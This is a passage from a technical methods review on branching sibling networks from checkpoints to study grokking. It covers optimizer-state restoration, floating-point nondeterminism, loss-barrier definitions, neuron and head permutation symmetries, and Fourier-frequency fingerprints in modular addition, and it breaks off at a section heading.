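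Addition modulo 97, with 26.5% of the pairs used for training, is closer to the usual grokking experiment. There, every order except sorting by answer led to generalisation. Averaged over five seeds, the better repeated order took 9% fewer epochs than reshuffling at a weight decay of 0.1, and 32% fewer at 0.01. Changing the weight decay had a far larger effect, with reshuffled runs taking 253 epochs at 0.1 and 1,776 at 0.01. Grokking also happens in full-batch training, which has no batch order, as in Lin and Wang's three tasks. LeDoux acknowledges this and limits the general claim to networks trained with SGD.

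Data order probably affects how fast a network generalises, and may decide whether it generalises when data are very scarce, but the delay occurs whatever the order. It is better to give each sibling its own fresh shuffles, because repeating one order in one sibling and reshuffling in the other compares two training recipes.

### Restoring the whole state

Adam and AdamW use a running average of each weight's squared gradients to scale that weight's updates. A checkpoint that saves only the weights does not include this average.

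*Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation* (Takahashi, 2026) shows how much optimizer state at the branch point can matter over a short horizon. Takahashi trained small networks by two routes until they scored alike on a set of measurements, then gave both the same ten steps of new training. Networks from one route shifted further towards the new task, by 0.195 on an index of how the network divides its capacity between two signals. Resetting Adam at the branch point shrank this difference to 0.010. In a separate comparison, swapping only Adam's averages of squared gradients between the two routes reversed the difference, from +0.197 to −0.127. The effect faded as training continued and was close to zero after 500 steps.

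In grokking, lost optimizer state may matter less for the final outcome. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) combines the weights of two runs into hybrid networks and continues training them with fresh optimizer averages, one run's averages, or the other's. The main results were the same in all three cases. However, *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) rewrites a network's weights without changing what it computes and finds that the copy then trains slightly worse than a control. Converting and keeping the optimizer state instead of resetting it shrank this gap by roughly 79%, though the comparison also changed how the learning rate continued.

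Losing the optimizer state usually disturbs training right after the branch. Adam with empty averages moves almost every weight by about the full learning rate on its first step, even weights with small gradients. This affects both siblings, so the barrier between them may look normal even though both have left the parent's path. An extra copy with nothing changed can reveal the problem, because it should retrace the parent.

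Before each branch, Truong's program confirms that the restored copy shares no memory with the checkpoint it came from. In some software the two can share memory, so training the first sibling silently changes the second's starting point. Comparing fingerprints of the siblings' starting weights would also reveal this problem.

Janati and colleagues found that a bad restart is hard to diagnose afterwards. They continued one run from step 44,000 in two control experiments that should have been identical. The logged losses and accuracies matched at step 44,000 but differed ten steps later. Test accuracy then fell temporarily to 17% in one copy and 44% in the other. Training was full-batch with no other randomness, but the checkpoints had not recorded the random-number state, hardware or software, and the original files no longer existed, so they could not identify the cause. When they later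 ran the same programs from another checkpoint, on one processor thread with deterministic settings, the copies stayed bit-for-bit identical for 2,000 steps.

### Rounding errors that change the outcome

Two runs with the same code, data and seed can differ because computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100, but adding 0.4 + 0.4 first and then 100 gives 101. Training a neural network involves adding millions of numbers at each step, and the order depends on the hardware and on how many processor threads share the work.

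Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, tested whether the number of threads affects grokking. Ootani took a language model with only 11,856 weights and trained it further on addition modulo 10, using 300 seeds. Ootani ran each seed once with one thread and once with four, keeping the data split, batch order and starting weights the same. A run counted as grokked if its held-out accuracy ever reached 70%.

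Going from one thread to four changed whether the model grokked for 49 of the 300 seeds. One seed went from 80% accuracy to 0%, and another from 25% to 100%. The total number of runs that grokked rose only from 74 to 81, a difference well within chance. Runs with four and sixteen threads gave identical results because the order of additions stopped changing after four. In a second comparison, moving from a CPU to a GPU changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds but left the number that grokked almost unchanged, at 86 against 85.

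Ootani's model differs a lot from the standard grokking experiment. There are only 100 possible sums, so the held-out set is tiny and a few answers can move a run across the threshold. The number of flips also depended on Ootani's choice of threshold, ranging from 8 to 23 in the GPU comparison. Training accuracy ran ahead of held-out accuracy only briefly, so there was hardly a plateau. The flips show that a single pair of runs can produce a large false effect, but not that the outcome was still open late in training, because the rounding differed from the first step. Ootani's early results suggested that a GPU suppressed grokking, at 45% against 95% on the CPU, but the difference vanished once the runs were paired by seed.

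Differences between machines can look like SGD noise when siblings run on different hardware, because the siblings can separate even with the same batch order. An experimenter can test for this by running a few pairs with nothing deliberately changed, split across machines in the same way as the real pairs. If 10% of these identical pairs and 12% of the reshuffled pairs end up with a barrier, batch order explains little of the separation. The problem is worst for experiments that change weights or apply pulses, which rely on everything else being identical. Keeping all siblings of a parent on one type of machine, with a fixed and reported thread count, avoids most of the problem.

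### A reliability check before the main experiment

Truong's study is the best example here of how to check that a branching experiment measures a property of the checkpoint rather than noise in the continuation. It tests whether a checkpoint responds consistently to repeated disturbances of the same kind, and whether responses vary more between checkpoints than between repeats.

Truong trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97, with half of the 9,409 pairs for training. Truong developed the method on five pairs of runs, then fixed the rules and trained ten new pairs. The two runs in each pair had the same starting weights and batches and differed only in weight decay, which was 0.5 in one and 1.0 in the other. All of these runs grokked. Truong then used a mechanical rule based on weight norm and training loss to select 114 checkpoints from before the transition, so that a checkpoint's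 response could not affect whether it was selected.

Truong continued each checkpoint as three pairs of branches. In each pair, one branch was a control and the other had its weight decay tripled for 200 steps and then restored. Both branches in a pair saw the same sequence of batches, which differed from pair to pair. Truong measured the response as the difference in log test loss between the pulsed branch and the control 500 steps after branching. Accuracy would have been a poor measure because, at that point, 61% of the checkpoints were still below 1% accuracy and 14% were above 99%.

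Before measuring anything, Truong ran a control branch twice from each of three checkpoints, taken early, midway and late in training, and required the two runs' weights, optimizer state and raw outputs to match bit for bit. Comparing accuracy would not have been enough, because two runs that have already diverged can have the same rounded accuracy.

The result is a ratio of variances:

ρ = (variance between checkpoints) / (variance between checkpoints + variance between repeats).

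At 500 steps ρ was 0.934, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.894 to 0.967. Almost all the variation came from real differences between checkpoints, so one pair of branches was usually enough to characterise a checkpoint. ρ fell to 0.59 at 1,000 steps and 0.53 at 2,000. The checkpoints still differed, but the noise from different batches had grown much faster. By the standard formula for the reliability of an average, averaging about eight repeats per checkpoint would bring ρ back to 0.9 at 2,000 steps. Sibling experiments on grokking often run for tens of thousands of steps, so three repeats may be far too few for them.

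Truong then tried to match checkpoints from independent runs. Fifteen measurements of the weights, internal activity and gradients helped to predict how a checkpoint would respond relative to others in its own run. It is less clear whether they helped to find a checkpoint in another run that would respond similarly. They made the matches 16.1% closer than loss and weight norm did alone, but 30% of the control tests, in which Truong shuffled the informative part of the measurements between runs, did as well or better. The method would have reliably detected a signal about eight times as strong as the one in the real measurements, so it may have missed a weaker one.

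The work covers one task, one small network and one kind of disturbance, and it measured test loss rather than barriers. Still, it suggests that checkpoints from two parents may not be interchangeable even if their loss, weight norm or phase match. Experiments should compare early and late branch points within each parent first, then combine the results across parents.

### How long to train the siblings

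Siblings need enough training to pass the transition. Late branches also need as much further training as early ones, a control that Frankle and colleagues applied to image classifiers. Most grokking runs use a constant learning rate, so the experimenter can train for longer without restarting a schedule. If a parent memorises at step 400 and groks at step 9,400, siblings branched at steps 400 and 8,000 could each get 20,000 more steps, ending at 20,400 and 28,000. With checkpoints saved along the way, the experimenter can also compare siblings at the same absolute step.

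Lin and Wang instead continue every branch to epoch 40,000. In their example run, the branch points ranged from epoch 375 to epoch 8,625, so the latest branches had about a fifth less training after the split than the earliest. This difference probably matters little in that run, because every branch still had more than 30,000 epochs left and the parent had grokked by about epoch 9,600. It would matter if training stopped at epoch 12,000.

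Some siblings will not grok before the training limit. Averaging grokking times over only the siblings that did makes a condition look faster than it is. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* counts each run that did not grok as taking 50,000 epochs, the training limit. If two siblings grok at epochs 10,000 and 20,000 and a third does not grok, the average over successes is 15,000, while this restricted mean is about 26,700. The restricted mean depends on the limit, so the experimenter should report the number of failures with it.

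Training well past the transition is also worthwhile. Janati and colleagues continued five of their grokked Muon runs with a lower learning rate, and all five collapsed thousands of steps after grokking, then returned to at least 99.6% test accuracy. Comparing runs at first crossing or at the end would miss such collapses.

### How many parents and siblings

A thousand siblings from one parent run provide a lot of evidence about that run but very little about training in general. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) uses the term pseudoreplication for the error of counting related observations as if they were independent. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) avoids this error by treating all runs restarted from one run's checkpoints as repeated measurements of that run.

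The cost of ignoring this depends on how alike siblings from one parent are. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) analyses 125 fine-tuned copies of BERT, made from 25 separately pretrained models. Which pretrained model a copy came from explained 38% of the variance on two tasks and 13% on a third. With m results per parent and a correlation r between results from the same parent, N results carry about as much information as

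N / (1 + (m − 1) r)

independent ones. Fifty sibling pairs from five parents, at r = 0.38, are worth about 11 independent pairs. Nobody has measured r for barriers around grokking, and it could be higher.

It is therefore usually better to spend computing time on more parents than on more siblings. A reasonable minimum is ten parents, with three siblings per branch point. Three siblings form three pairs, so a single odd sibling shows up as a barrier in two of them. Ten parents still give only a rough estimate of a rate. Ootani puts the uncertainty of a grokking rate from ten seeds at 15 to 30 percentage points either way. The 59 connected pairs that the previous section calculated for claiming that siblings almost never separate should come from 59 different parents.

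Confidence intervals should also come from resampling parents. Lin and Wang produced 239,260 branches from only 70 parents, and they resample the parents. Truong resamples pairs of runs, because the two runs in a pair share starting weights and batches. Parents that share a train-test split support conclusions only about that split, since Tian and colleagues found that the split can determine whether a network groks. Janati and colleagues draw a new split for each seed, whereas Lin and Wang use one split per task.

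Choosing only parents with a clean transition introduces a bias. In Lin and Wang's first task, 177 of 1,000 runs reached 95% test accuracy by the end of training, and 105 of those also had a long plateau and a sharp rise. They analysed 30 of the 105. In their second task, 24 of 508 runs qualified. A sharp transition makes timing easier to measure, but the screening may discard runs whose outcome was in doubt, which are the most likely to have siblings that separate.

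This kind of selection shows up as siblings that do worse than their parents. The experimenter chose each parent because it grokked, and a sibling with different noise may not. In Lin and Wang's first task, some parents had many branches that never reached 95%, even with up to four times as long as the parents had. The pulses may have caused some of these failures, so the failures alone do not prove selection. The third task eases the concern about selection, because Lin and Wang used its first 16 seeds without screening and saw the same general pattern.

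If screening is unavoidable, the experimenter should report how many runs failed it and also branch from a random sample of the failed runs. The experimenter should then measure the barrier between two fresh siblings rather than between a sibling and the parent, because the screening selected the parent's own continuation.

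## Measuring the barrier between siblings

The straight-line test gives a curve of loss against position on the line between two siblings, and the barrier summarizes this curve as one number. Researchers define the barrier in several ways, and around a transition the choice of definition can determine whether a pair counts as connected.

### Two formulas

Let L(s) be the loss of the mixture (1 − s)A + sB, where A and B are the two siblings' weights. L(0) is then the loss of A, and L(1) is the loss of B. Frankle and colleagues take the highest point on the curve and subtract the mean of the two endpoint losses:

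barrier = max L(s) − [L(0) + L(1)] / 2.

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, instead draw a straight line on the graph from one endpoint loss to the other, known as the chord, and take the curve's largest excess over it:

barrier = max { L(s) − [(1 − s) L(0) + s L(1)] }.

Suppose an experimenter evaluates five points on the line and finds these losses:

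| Position s | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Mean of the endpoints | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chord | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The peak is 0.45, so the first formula gives a barrier of 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20. The curve never rises above the chord, so the second formula gives 0. No mixture has a higher loss than B, so the 0.20 comes entirely from the difference between the endpoint losses. The peak is always at least as high as the worse endpoint, so the first formula always gives at least half the gap between the endpoint losses. The two formulas never differ by more than half the gap, so they agree when the endpoint losses are equal.

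The choice of formula hardly matters for image classifiers trained by one recipe, because siblings finish with nearly the same error. It matters most when one sibling has gone through a transition and the other has not. If one has grokked, with a test loss of 0.02, while the other is still on the plateau with a test loss of 6, the first formula gives a barrier of at least 2.99 regardless of the losses between them. Lin and Wang use the chord so that a difference in loss between the endpoints does not count as a barrier.

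Measuring from the chord can also mislead. Suppose the test loss at five evenly spaced points on the line from a plateau checkpoint to a grokked one is 8, 7, 6, 3 and 0. The loss never rises, but at the midpoint it is 2 above the chord, so the second formula gives a barrier of 2. The first formula gives 4. When the endpoints are this unequal, it helps to also report how far the loss rises above the worse endpoint, which is 0 here. That number misses any ridge lower than the worse endpoint, as in a path of 8, 1, 5 and 0, so the experimenter should also publish the whole curve.

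### Training loss or test loss

On a grokking plateau, both siblings have a training loss near zero, so the barrier formulas agree and any ridge in the training loss is easy to see.

Test measurements are much less useful when both siblings have only memorised their training pairs. On addition modulo 113, each such sibling gets about 99% of the held-out pairs wrong. A mixture can do at most about one percentage point worse, so the pair automatically passes the 2-point margin of Frankle and colleagues. Test loss can also mislead. Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of ln 113, or about 4.7, and a network that is confident in wrong answers can have a far higher loss. Mixing two such networks may make them less confident, which lowers the test loss even if the mixture has forgotten the training pairs. In *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues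 (2024) warn more generally that when both endpoints perform badly, or one performs much better than the other, the absence of a barrier does not mean that the mixture performs well.

After grokking, training and test loss are both low at the two endpoints, but the barriers measured with them can still differ. Lin and Wang ran a version of their experiment on addition modulo 97 that replaced weight decay with an ℓ1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights. They changed the strength of the penalty for 500 updates, then compared each branch with the unchanged run, taking each at the point where it first reached 95% test accuracy. The test-loss barrier was close to zero for most branch points, while the training-loss barrier started higher and collapsed only for late branch points. From the test loss alone, a reader would conclude that the outcome was settled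 almost from the start of the scan. They show only a few such runs, but the difference is a good reason to measure both losses.

Both measurements leave out the penalty. Including it would make barriers look smaller, because the ℓ1 penalty on a weighted average of two networks' weights is never more than the same weighted average of their penalties. The same is true of a penalty on squared weights.

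Interpolation can also produce a loss barrier without an error barrier. If the probability that a network gives to the right answer falls from 0.999 to 0.6 at the midpoint, its loss rises from 0.001 to 0.51, but its error does not change. Such a barrier often means that the mixture gives the same answers with lower probability.

### Same step or same milestone

The experimenter must also choose which checkpoint of each sibling to compare. In image classifiers, comparing siblings at the same training step usually works. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) point out in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* that siblings branched after the stability point stay connected throughout training, not just at the end. Siblings that grok at different times, however, need the matched-event endpoints described earlier.

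A barrier measured when each sibling first crosses an accuracy threshold may be temporary, however. The networks are in the middle of their transition, their weights may still be moving quickly, and some of the memorised solution may remain. A second comparison, a fixed number of steps after each sibling's own milestone, would show whether the barrier disappears once both networks settle. Siblings with equal accuracy can still have different losses, so matching events reduces the problem with the first formula without removing it.

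Lin and Wang measure every branch of a parent against one shared endpoint, the unchanged run at 95%. This keeps the number of comparisons low, but if that checkpoint happens to be unusual, every barrier for that parent is affected. Comparing siblings with each other as well would reveal this.

### How many points on the line

A finite set of mixtures may miss the peak, so for a given pair and dataset the measured barrier is a lower bound on the true one. Frankle and colleagues use 30 points, spaced about 3.4% of the line apart, and Lin and Wang use 51, about 2% apart. Entezari and colleagues found that the loss at the midpoint was within 0.0001 of the peak for their image classifiers, so they report only the midpoint. Adilova and colleagues also use only the midpoint, because they are interested in averaging networks. They note that interpolation curves look smooth in practice, but nobody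 has proved that they must be.

Measuring only at the midpoint is a reasonable shortcut for two networks of similar quality. There is no reason to expect the peak there when one network has grokked and the other has not, or when one lies in a much narrower valley.

Even between similar networks, the curve can have structure that a coarse grid misses. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of ResNet-20 classifiers independently, reordered the neurons of one network to match the other, and evaluated 25 points on the line between them. Test accuracy rose slightly near both ends, the "Brief Unexpected Mid-Interpolation Peak" of the title, before falling towards the middle. In networks 16 times the usual width, a mixture of nine tenths of one network and one tenth of the other was on average 0.18 percentage points more accurate than the nearer endpoint. Without reordering,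 the same mixtures were on average slightly worse than the endpoints.

A five-point grid would have missed this narrow improvement, and would also miss an equally narrow rise in loss. Missing the improvement does not change the barrier, which depends on the worst point on the path, but it affects any measure that uses the best point, such as the ratio of the highest loss to the lowest.

A finer grid takes more computing time and can also inflate the measured barrier, since the maximum of many slightly noisy values tends to be too high. Kiss and colleagues provide an indirect estimate of the size of this effect. They moved from a trained network in a random direction, where they expected no improvement. At a fixed distance they found none, with an average change of −0.002 points. When they picked the best point on the path using the test set, the average apparent gain was 0.031 points. Taking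 the worst point inflates a barrier in the same way. The effect is tiny here, but it would be larger with a small evaluation set.

Evaluating small networks on modular arithmetic takes so little compute that the experimenter can use 201 points along the path between siblings. For a language model, it makes more sense to evaluate about 25 points on a fixed sample of text, add more around the one with the highest loss, and then measure the loss at the highest point again on fresh text. Measuring again on fresh text removes the bias from choosing the worst point.

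### What counts as zero

The 2-point margin of Frankle and colleagues applies to classification error and has no direct equivalent for loss. According to Sharma and colleagues, researchers usually set the threshold at the expected noise in the measured loss. But Sharma and colleagues call networks "essentially linearly connected" when reordering neurons greatly lowers the barrier, even if the remaining error barrier is 3–8%, which is above the 2-point margin.

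In modular arithmetic, sampling noise is a poor guide for judging barriers. The held-out set usually contains every pair missing from the training set, so it is not a sample from a larger population, and even a very small barrier is a real property of the two networks. The experimenter has to decide how large a barrier matters.

Whether a barrier counts as small depends on what it is compared with. In Speck and Shepard's GPT-2 experiments, the barrier between models trained from different seeds was 4.93 nats, and the barrier between a model that saw an unusual passage and a twin that did not was about 0.15 nats. The smaller barrier is about 3% of the larger one, but it is more than half of the roughly 0.25 nats by which Olsson and colleagues' models improved their use of long contexts when induction heads formed.

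It is best to report a barrier next to two reference values. The upper one is the barrier between runs from different seeds, and the lower one is the barrier between copies with nothing deliberately changed, which the experimenter needs anyway to check for differences between machines. If training is exactly repeatable, those copies are identical and their barrier is zero. Any threshold above zero is then a judgement about how large a barrier matters, and the experimenter should choose it before seeing the results.

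Studies differ on all of these choices:

| Study | Measured on | Baseline | Points evaluated | Treated as connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankle and colleagues | Training and test error | Mean of the endpoints | 30 | Below 2 percentage points |
| Entezari and colleagues | Mainly training loss | Chord | Midpoint | About zero |
| Adilova and colleagues | Mainly training loss | Mean of the endpoints | Midpoint | Within about 2% |
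| Lin and Wang | Test loss, plus training loss for ℓ1 | Chord | 51 | Near zero |

### Stored normalisation statistics

Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which rescales each internal signal using a mean and variance stored during training. These stored values are wrong for a mixture of two networks. If a signal has variance v in both networks, and the two versions have correlation r, their average has variance v(1 + r)/2, which is half the original variance when the versions are uncorrelated. The mixture then divides by a number that is too large, and the error can grow from layer to layer.

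*REPAIR* (2022) calls this variance collapse and corrects it by rescaling the mixture's internal signals, with new statistics estimated from about 5,000 training examples. This greatly reduced the barrier between ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. Part of the barrier between such networks is therefore an artefact of the stored statistics, although the corrected mixture no longer lies on the straight line between them. Adilova and colleagues avoid the problem by removing batch normalisation from their ResNet-18.

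Siblings that branch late have highly correlated signals, so the variance falls less, by only 5% at r = 0.9. Uncorrected statistics therefore inflate the barriers of early-branched siblings more than those of late-branched ones, which could exaggerate the contrast the experiment is meant to detect. Transformers mostly use layer normalisation, which calculates its statistics afresh for each input and stores none. Lin and Wang could evaluate their mixtures directly because none of their networks stored such statistics.

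### Relabelled neurons and attention heads

Reordering a network's neurons can create a barrier without changing what the network computes. A network with one input x and two hidden neurons shows how. Each neuron multiplies x by its incoming weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies by its outgoing weight. Both weights are 1 for the first neuron and −1 for the second. The network's output is the sum of the two neurons' contributions, which always equals x. For x = 3, the first neuron contributes 3 and the second 0. For x = −3, they contribute 0 and −3.

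Swapping the two neurons leaves the output equal to x but turns every 1 in the list of weights into −1 and every −1 into 1. The midpoint between the original and swapped networks therefore has all-zero weights and outputs 0 for every input. This barrier comes entirely from the order in which the neurons are listed. A layer of 128 neurons, the width that Lin and Wang use in two of their tasks, can be ordered in about 10²¹⁵ ways.

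Attention heads have the same symmetry. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so reordering the heads doesn't change the layer's output as long as each head's weights move together (*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, 2026). Two siblings could therefore have a barrier between them only because they formed equivalent induction heads in different positions of the same layer.

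The weights inside a head can also change without changing what the head computes, and reordering cannot correct for this. A head decides where to attend by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. Flipping the sign of all its query weights and all its key weights leaves every product unchanged. At the midpoint between the original head and the flipped one, all these weights are zero, and the head attends equally to every token it can see. More generally, any invertible transformation of the queries works if the keys undergo the matching inverse one, and the weights that determine the head's output have a similar freedom. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) therefore treats a wider class of symmetries than reordering. For independently trained transformers, a barrier that remains after reordering neurons and heads may still be an artefact of these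 symmetries.

### When siblings need alignment

Alignment means reordering one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible. Weight matching compares the two networks' weights, and activation matching compares their neurons' activity on training data. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that, with the right reordering, most networks that SGD finds would have no barrier between them. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) introduced practical alignment algorithms that removed the barrier between large ResNets but did not work for thin networks. Grokking experiments mostly use small networks, so alignment may fail on them too.

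Siblings start from the same weights, so each neuron in one initially corresponds to the neuron at the same position in the other. If each neuron already has a settled role at the branch point, further training is unlikely to swap roles between neurons. This is why Lin and Wang interpolate their branches without alignment. At an early branch point, many neurons have no clear role yet, and different noise could give the same role to different neurons in each sibling.

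Sharma and colleagues tested whether a single reordering of neurons can align two networks throughout training. They trained two VGG-16 classifiers from separate random starts, found a reordering that matched the finished networks, and applied it to every earlier pair of checkpoints. With the reordering, the error barrier was 3–8% throughout training, compared with about 70% between the finished networks without it.

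They then branched new siblings from each of the two parents and applied the reordering they had calculated from the parents alone. It worked for siblings branched after about epoch 5, which is also when siblings of the same parent became linearly connected to each other. This suggests that neurons keep their roles from the stability point onward, at least in that network. Idle neurons that a later transition might bring into use may not have fixed roles yet, so siblings that branch early on a grokking plateau could still need alignment.

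Alignment works better on finished networks. Weight matching relies on large weights, which appear later in training, and it failed on checkpoints from before about epoch 80. The experimenter can therefore calculate the reordering after both siblings have grokked and apply it to their plateau checkpoints. Activation matching was generally more reliable than weight matching.

If two siblings can be aligned by reordering their neurons, they found closely related solutions. Failure to align them shows very little, because there are too many orders to check and the algorithms are approximate. Sharma and colleagues do not treat failure as evidence either way. They also found a much larger barrier between two networks when each was aligned to a third than when the two were aligned directly. With three siblings from one branch point, it is therefore better to align each pair directly.

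The barrier without alignment is still the main result for the question of early commitment. If siblings end in different regions that are relabelled versions of each other, the branch point did not fix the region, even though the siblings may have learned the same algorithm. Reporting the barrier both with and without alignment, as Kwok and colleagues do, lets a reader tell whether siblings share a region and, if not, whether their regions differ only by relabelling.

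### What a zero barrier can miss

Two nearly identical networks have no barrier between them, whatever the landscape looks like. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) makes this point about copies of CLIP, a model that links images and text, each fine-tuned on a different small set of examples. The copies had no barriers between them, and on two of the datasets the best mixture beat the better endpoint by an average of 0.07 to 0.12 in test loss, which is possible only if the endpoints differ. Experimenters should therefore report the distance between late-branching siblings relative to how far each has moved since branching.

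Interpolating only part of the network is also a weak test. Adilova and colleagues averaged one layer at a time and left the others as they were. In their ResNet-18 experiment on CIFAR-10, the barrier for the whole network was 2.3 at the end of training, but for any single layer it was at most 0.2. The same was mostly true of a small GPT-like language model. An experimenter who interpolates only the layer containing the induction heads would therefore normally find little or no barrier, even between networks with a large overall barrier.

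The loss can also stay low on the line while its curvature rises, which, as described earlier, could keep siblings apart when training is noisy. Di Carlo and colleagues measured the curvature on straight lines between ResNet-20 siblings. At each point they took a direction in weight space, calculated how the slope of the loss changes along it, turned the direction towards that change, and repeated. After a few rounds, this finds the direction in which the slope changes fastest, and that rate of change is the curvature.

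For both the loss and the curvature, they computed the ratio of the highest value on the line to the lowest. The loss had the larger ratio among siblings that branched early, and the curvature did among those that branched later. A ResNet-110 on a harder dataset gave the same pattern.

The comparison is inexact because a ratio of losses depends heavily on how close the lowest loss is to zero, and because the sharpest direction is only one of many that could push a network along the line. Di Carlo and colleagues also demonstrated the drift only on curved paths between independently trained networks. For siblings, they showed the bump in curvature but did not test whether it kept the networks apart. An experimenter could test this by choosing two siblings with a flat loss along the line between them, starting training at the midpoint, and checking whether the network drifts back towards one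 of them.

### Straight lines and curved paths

Di Carlo and colleagues built their curved paths with an existing algorithm that places several networks along the straight line between two trained ones and links neighbours with imaginary springs. It trains these intermediate networks to lower their loss while the springs keep them spread out, and adds more networks wherever the loss between neighbours is still too high. The resulting path is a chain of short straight segments, and the loss along it was often lower than at the endpoints.

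An algorithm that searches for a curved, low-loss path usually finds one between image classifiers, even those trained from separate random starts. Tian and colleagues found such paths between grokked networks too. Frankle and colleagues expected curved paths to connect all the networks they examined, including siblings whose mixtures were no better than guessing, so finding one would not distinguish stable branch points from unstable ones. A straight line is a stricter test because it cannot be bent to avoid high loss.

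## Comparing what siblings do and how they do it

The loss barrier between two siblings doesn't show what either of them does. Siblings with no barrier between them can grok at different times, as Lin and Wang's branches did when the weight-decay pulse came late in the plateau. A large barrier can also separate two copies of the same network whose neurons are in a different order. Telling such cases apart requires comparing the siblings' behaviour and, where possible, the mechanism behind it.

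### Timing and answers

The gap between two siblings' grokking times is hard to interpret without knowing how much independent runs differ. Janati and colleagues' AdamW runs grokked thousands of steps apart, so if two siblings branched from one of those runs grokked within 300 steps of each other, they would have inherited most of their timing from the checkpoint. By contrast, Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained 15 small feed-forward networks on addition modulo 97 from different random starts, and the networks grokked at step 12,600 on average, with a standard deviation of about 300 steps. A 300-step gap between siblings in that setting would not be evidence of a shared history.

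Disagreement, the share of inputs on which two networks give different answers, can show differences that accuracy misses. If two siblings each get 50 of 1,000 held-out pairs wrong, they may disagree on none of the pairs or on as many as 100, depending on whether they make the same mistakes.

Disagreement is especially useful on a grokking plateau, where siblings get almost every held-out pair wrong but may give different wrong answers. With 113 possible answers, two unrelated sets of guesses match on about 1% of pairs. Siblings that match on 40% of pairs therefore have a lot in common, even if their accuracy is no better than chance.

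After grokking in modular arithmetic, disagreement can no longer distinguish siblings, because both are right on every pair and there are no other inputs to try. Other tasks allow shifted inputs, which differ from the training data in a controlled way, so that strategies that agree on ordinary inputs give different answers. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, compared many fine-tuned copies of BERT and found clusters of models that were linearly connected to one another but not to models outside the cluster. They used specially built test sentences for a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and found that one cluster relied on the words the sentences shared, whatever their order, while the other relied on syntax.

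### Similarity of internal activations

Activations are the signals that neurons produce for a given input. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common score for comparing them, measures whether inputs that produce similar activations in one network also do so in the other. Reordering a network's neurons does not change the score. Kwok and colleagues report a version of CKA alongside the barrier. They caution that two networks with similar activations are not necessarily in the same region, since differently arranged weights can produce the same activations.

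A low score is also ambiguous, because networks that compute the same function can have different activations. For example, doubling one neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights changes its activations, but in many networks it leaves the output unchanged. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) examines this in deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. Some solutions process parts of the input that the task does not need, and others ignore them. How well one network's activations predicted another's depended mainly on which kind of solution each had, and much less on whether the two computed the same function. Comparing siblings soon after grokking could be misleading in a similar way if one still retains more of its memorised solution than the other.

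### Fourier frequencies as a fingerprint

In modular addition, an experimenter can look at the solution itself. The networks place the numbers on circles. On the circle of frequency k, the number t sits at the angle 2πkt/p, where p is the modulus. Adding b means rotating by b's angle, and the network scores each candidate answer c by roughly

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

which is highest at the correct sum. One circle separates the answers poorly. For p = 113, the correct answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answers score 0.998. The closest wrong answers differ from one frequency to the next, so adding up several circles makes the correct answer stand out. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, found that trained networks keep three to five circles. When they removed all but one, the network could no longer add. With two the loss was still high, and with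 three it was close to zero.

Frequencies k and p − k describe the same circle, so there are 56 distinct frequencies modulo 113 and 367,290 possible sets of four. This makes the set a useful fingerprint. To read it, the experimenter takes the embedding, the table that assigns a vector Eₙ to each number n, and calculates the strength of each frequency:

strength(k) = Σⱼ | Σₙ Eₙ,ⱼ · e^(−2πikn/p) |²,

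where j runs over the coordinates of the vectors. Changing the order of the coordinates changes only the order of the terms in the outer sum, so it cannot change the strength. If one network has all its strength at frequencies 3, 20 and 41 and another at 17, 28 and 50, no permutation of neurons can turn one into the other. Aligning the two networks therefore cannot make their solutions match.

The two networks still use the same algorithm. Replacing every number t by 81t modulo 113 turns frequency 3 into frequency 17, because 3 × 81 = 243 = 2 × 113 + 17. But this relabels the numbers, and the task fixes their labels, so no rearrangement inside the network has the same effect. The experimenter should decide in advance whether "the same mechanism" means the same algorithm or the same frequencies. Frequencies are more informative for studying early commitment, since nearly all networks that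 grok this task would count as using the same algorithm.

The fingerprint is sharper in some networks than in others. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) compares a transformer with two feed-forward networks on addition modulo 97, with one run of each. The five strongest frequencies held 98.5% of the embedding's total strength in the transformer but only about 75% in the feed-forward networks. In Ootani's tiny language model, the embedding did not show whether a network had generalised. Networks that generalised had regular waves in their output scores across the grid of number pairs, so the output scores are the better place to look in very small networks.

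The frequencies can also be present well before the network generalises. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes a run on addition modulo 113 in which the same three circles dominated the embedding before, during and after grokking, with smaller peaks before grokking. This is only one run, but siblings branched from a pre-grokking checkpoint of such a run would probably share frequencies because the parent already had them.

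A second test checks that the behaviour depends on the frequencies. Nanda and colleagues' restricted loss keeps only the components of the output at the network's main frequencies, and their excluded loss removes them. An experimenter could calculate both for one sibling using the other's frequencies. If the siblings share a solution, the restricted loss should stay low and the excluded loss should be high. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, the restricted loss had fallen halfway about 2,000 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, so the test can detect a shared solution before the jump in accuracy is complete.

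### How frequencies compete

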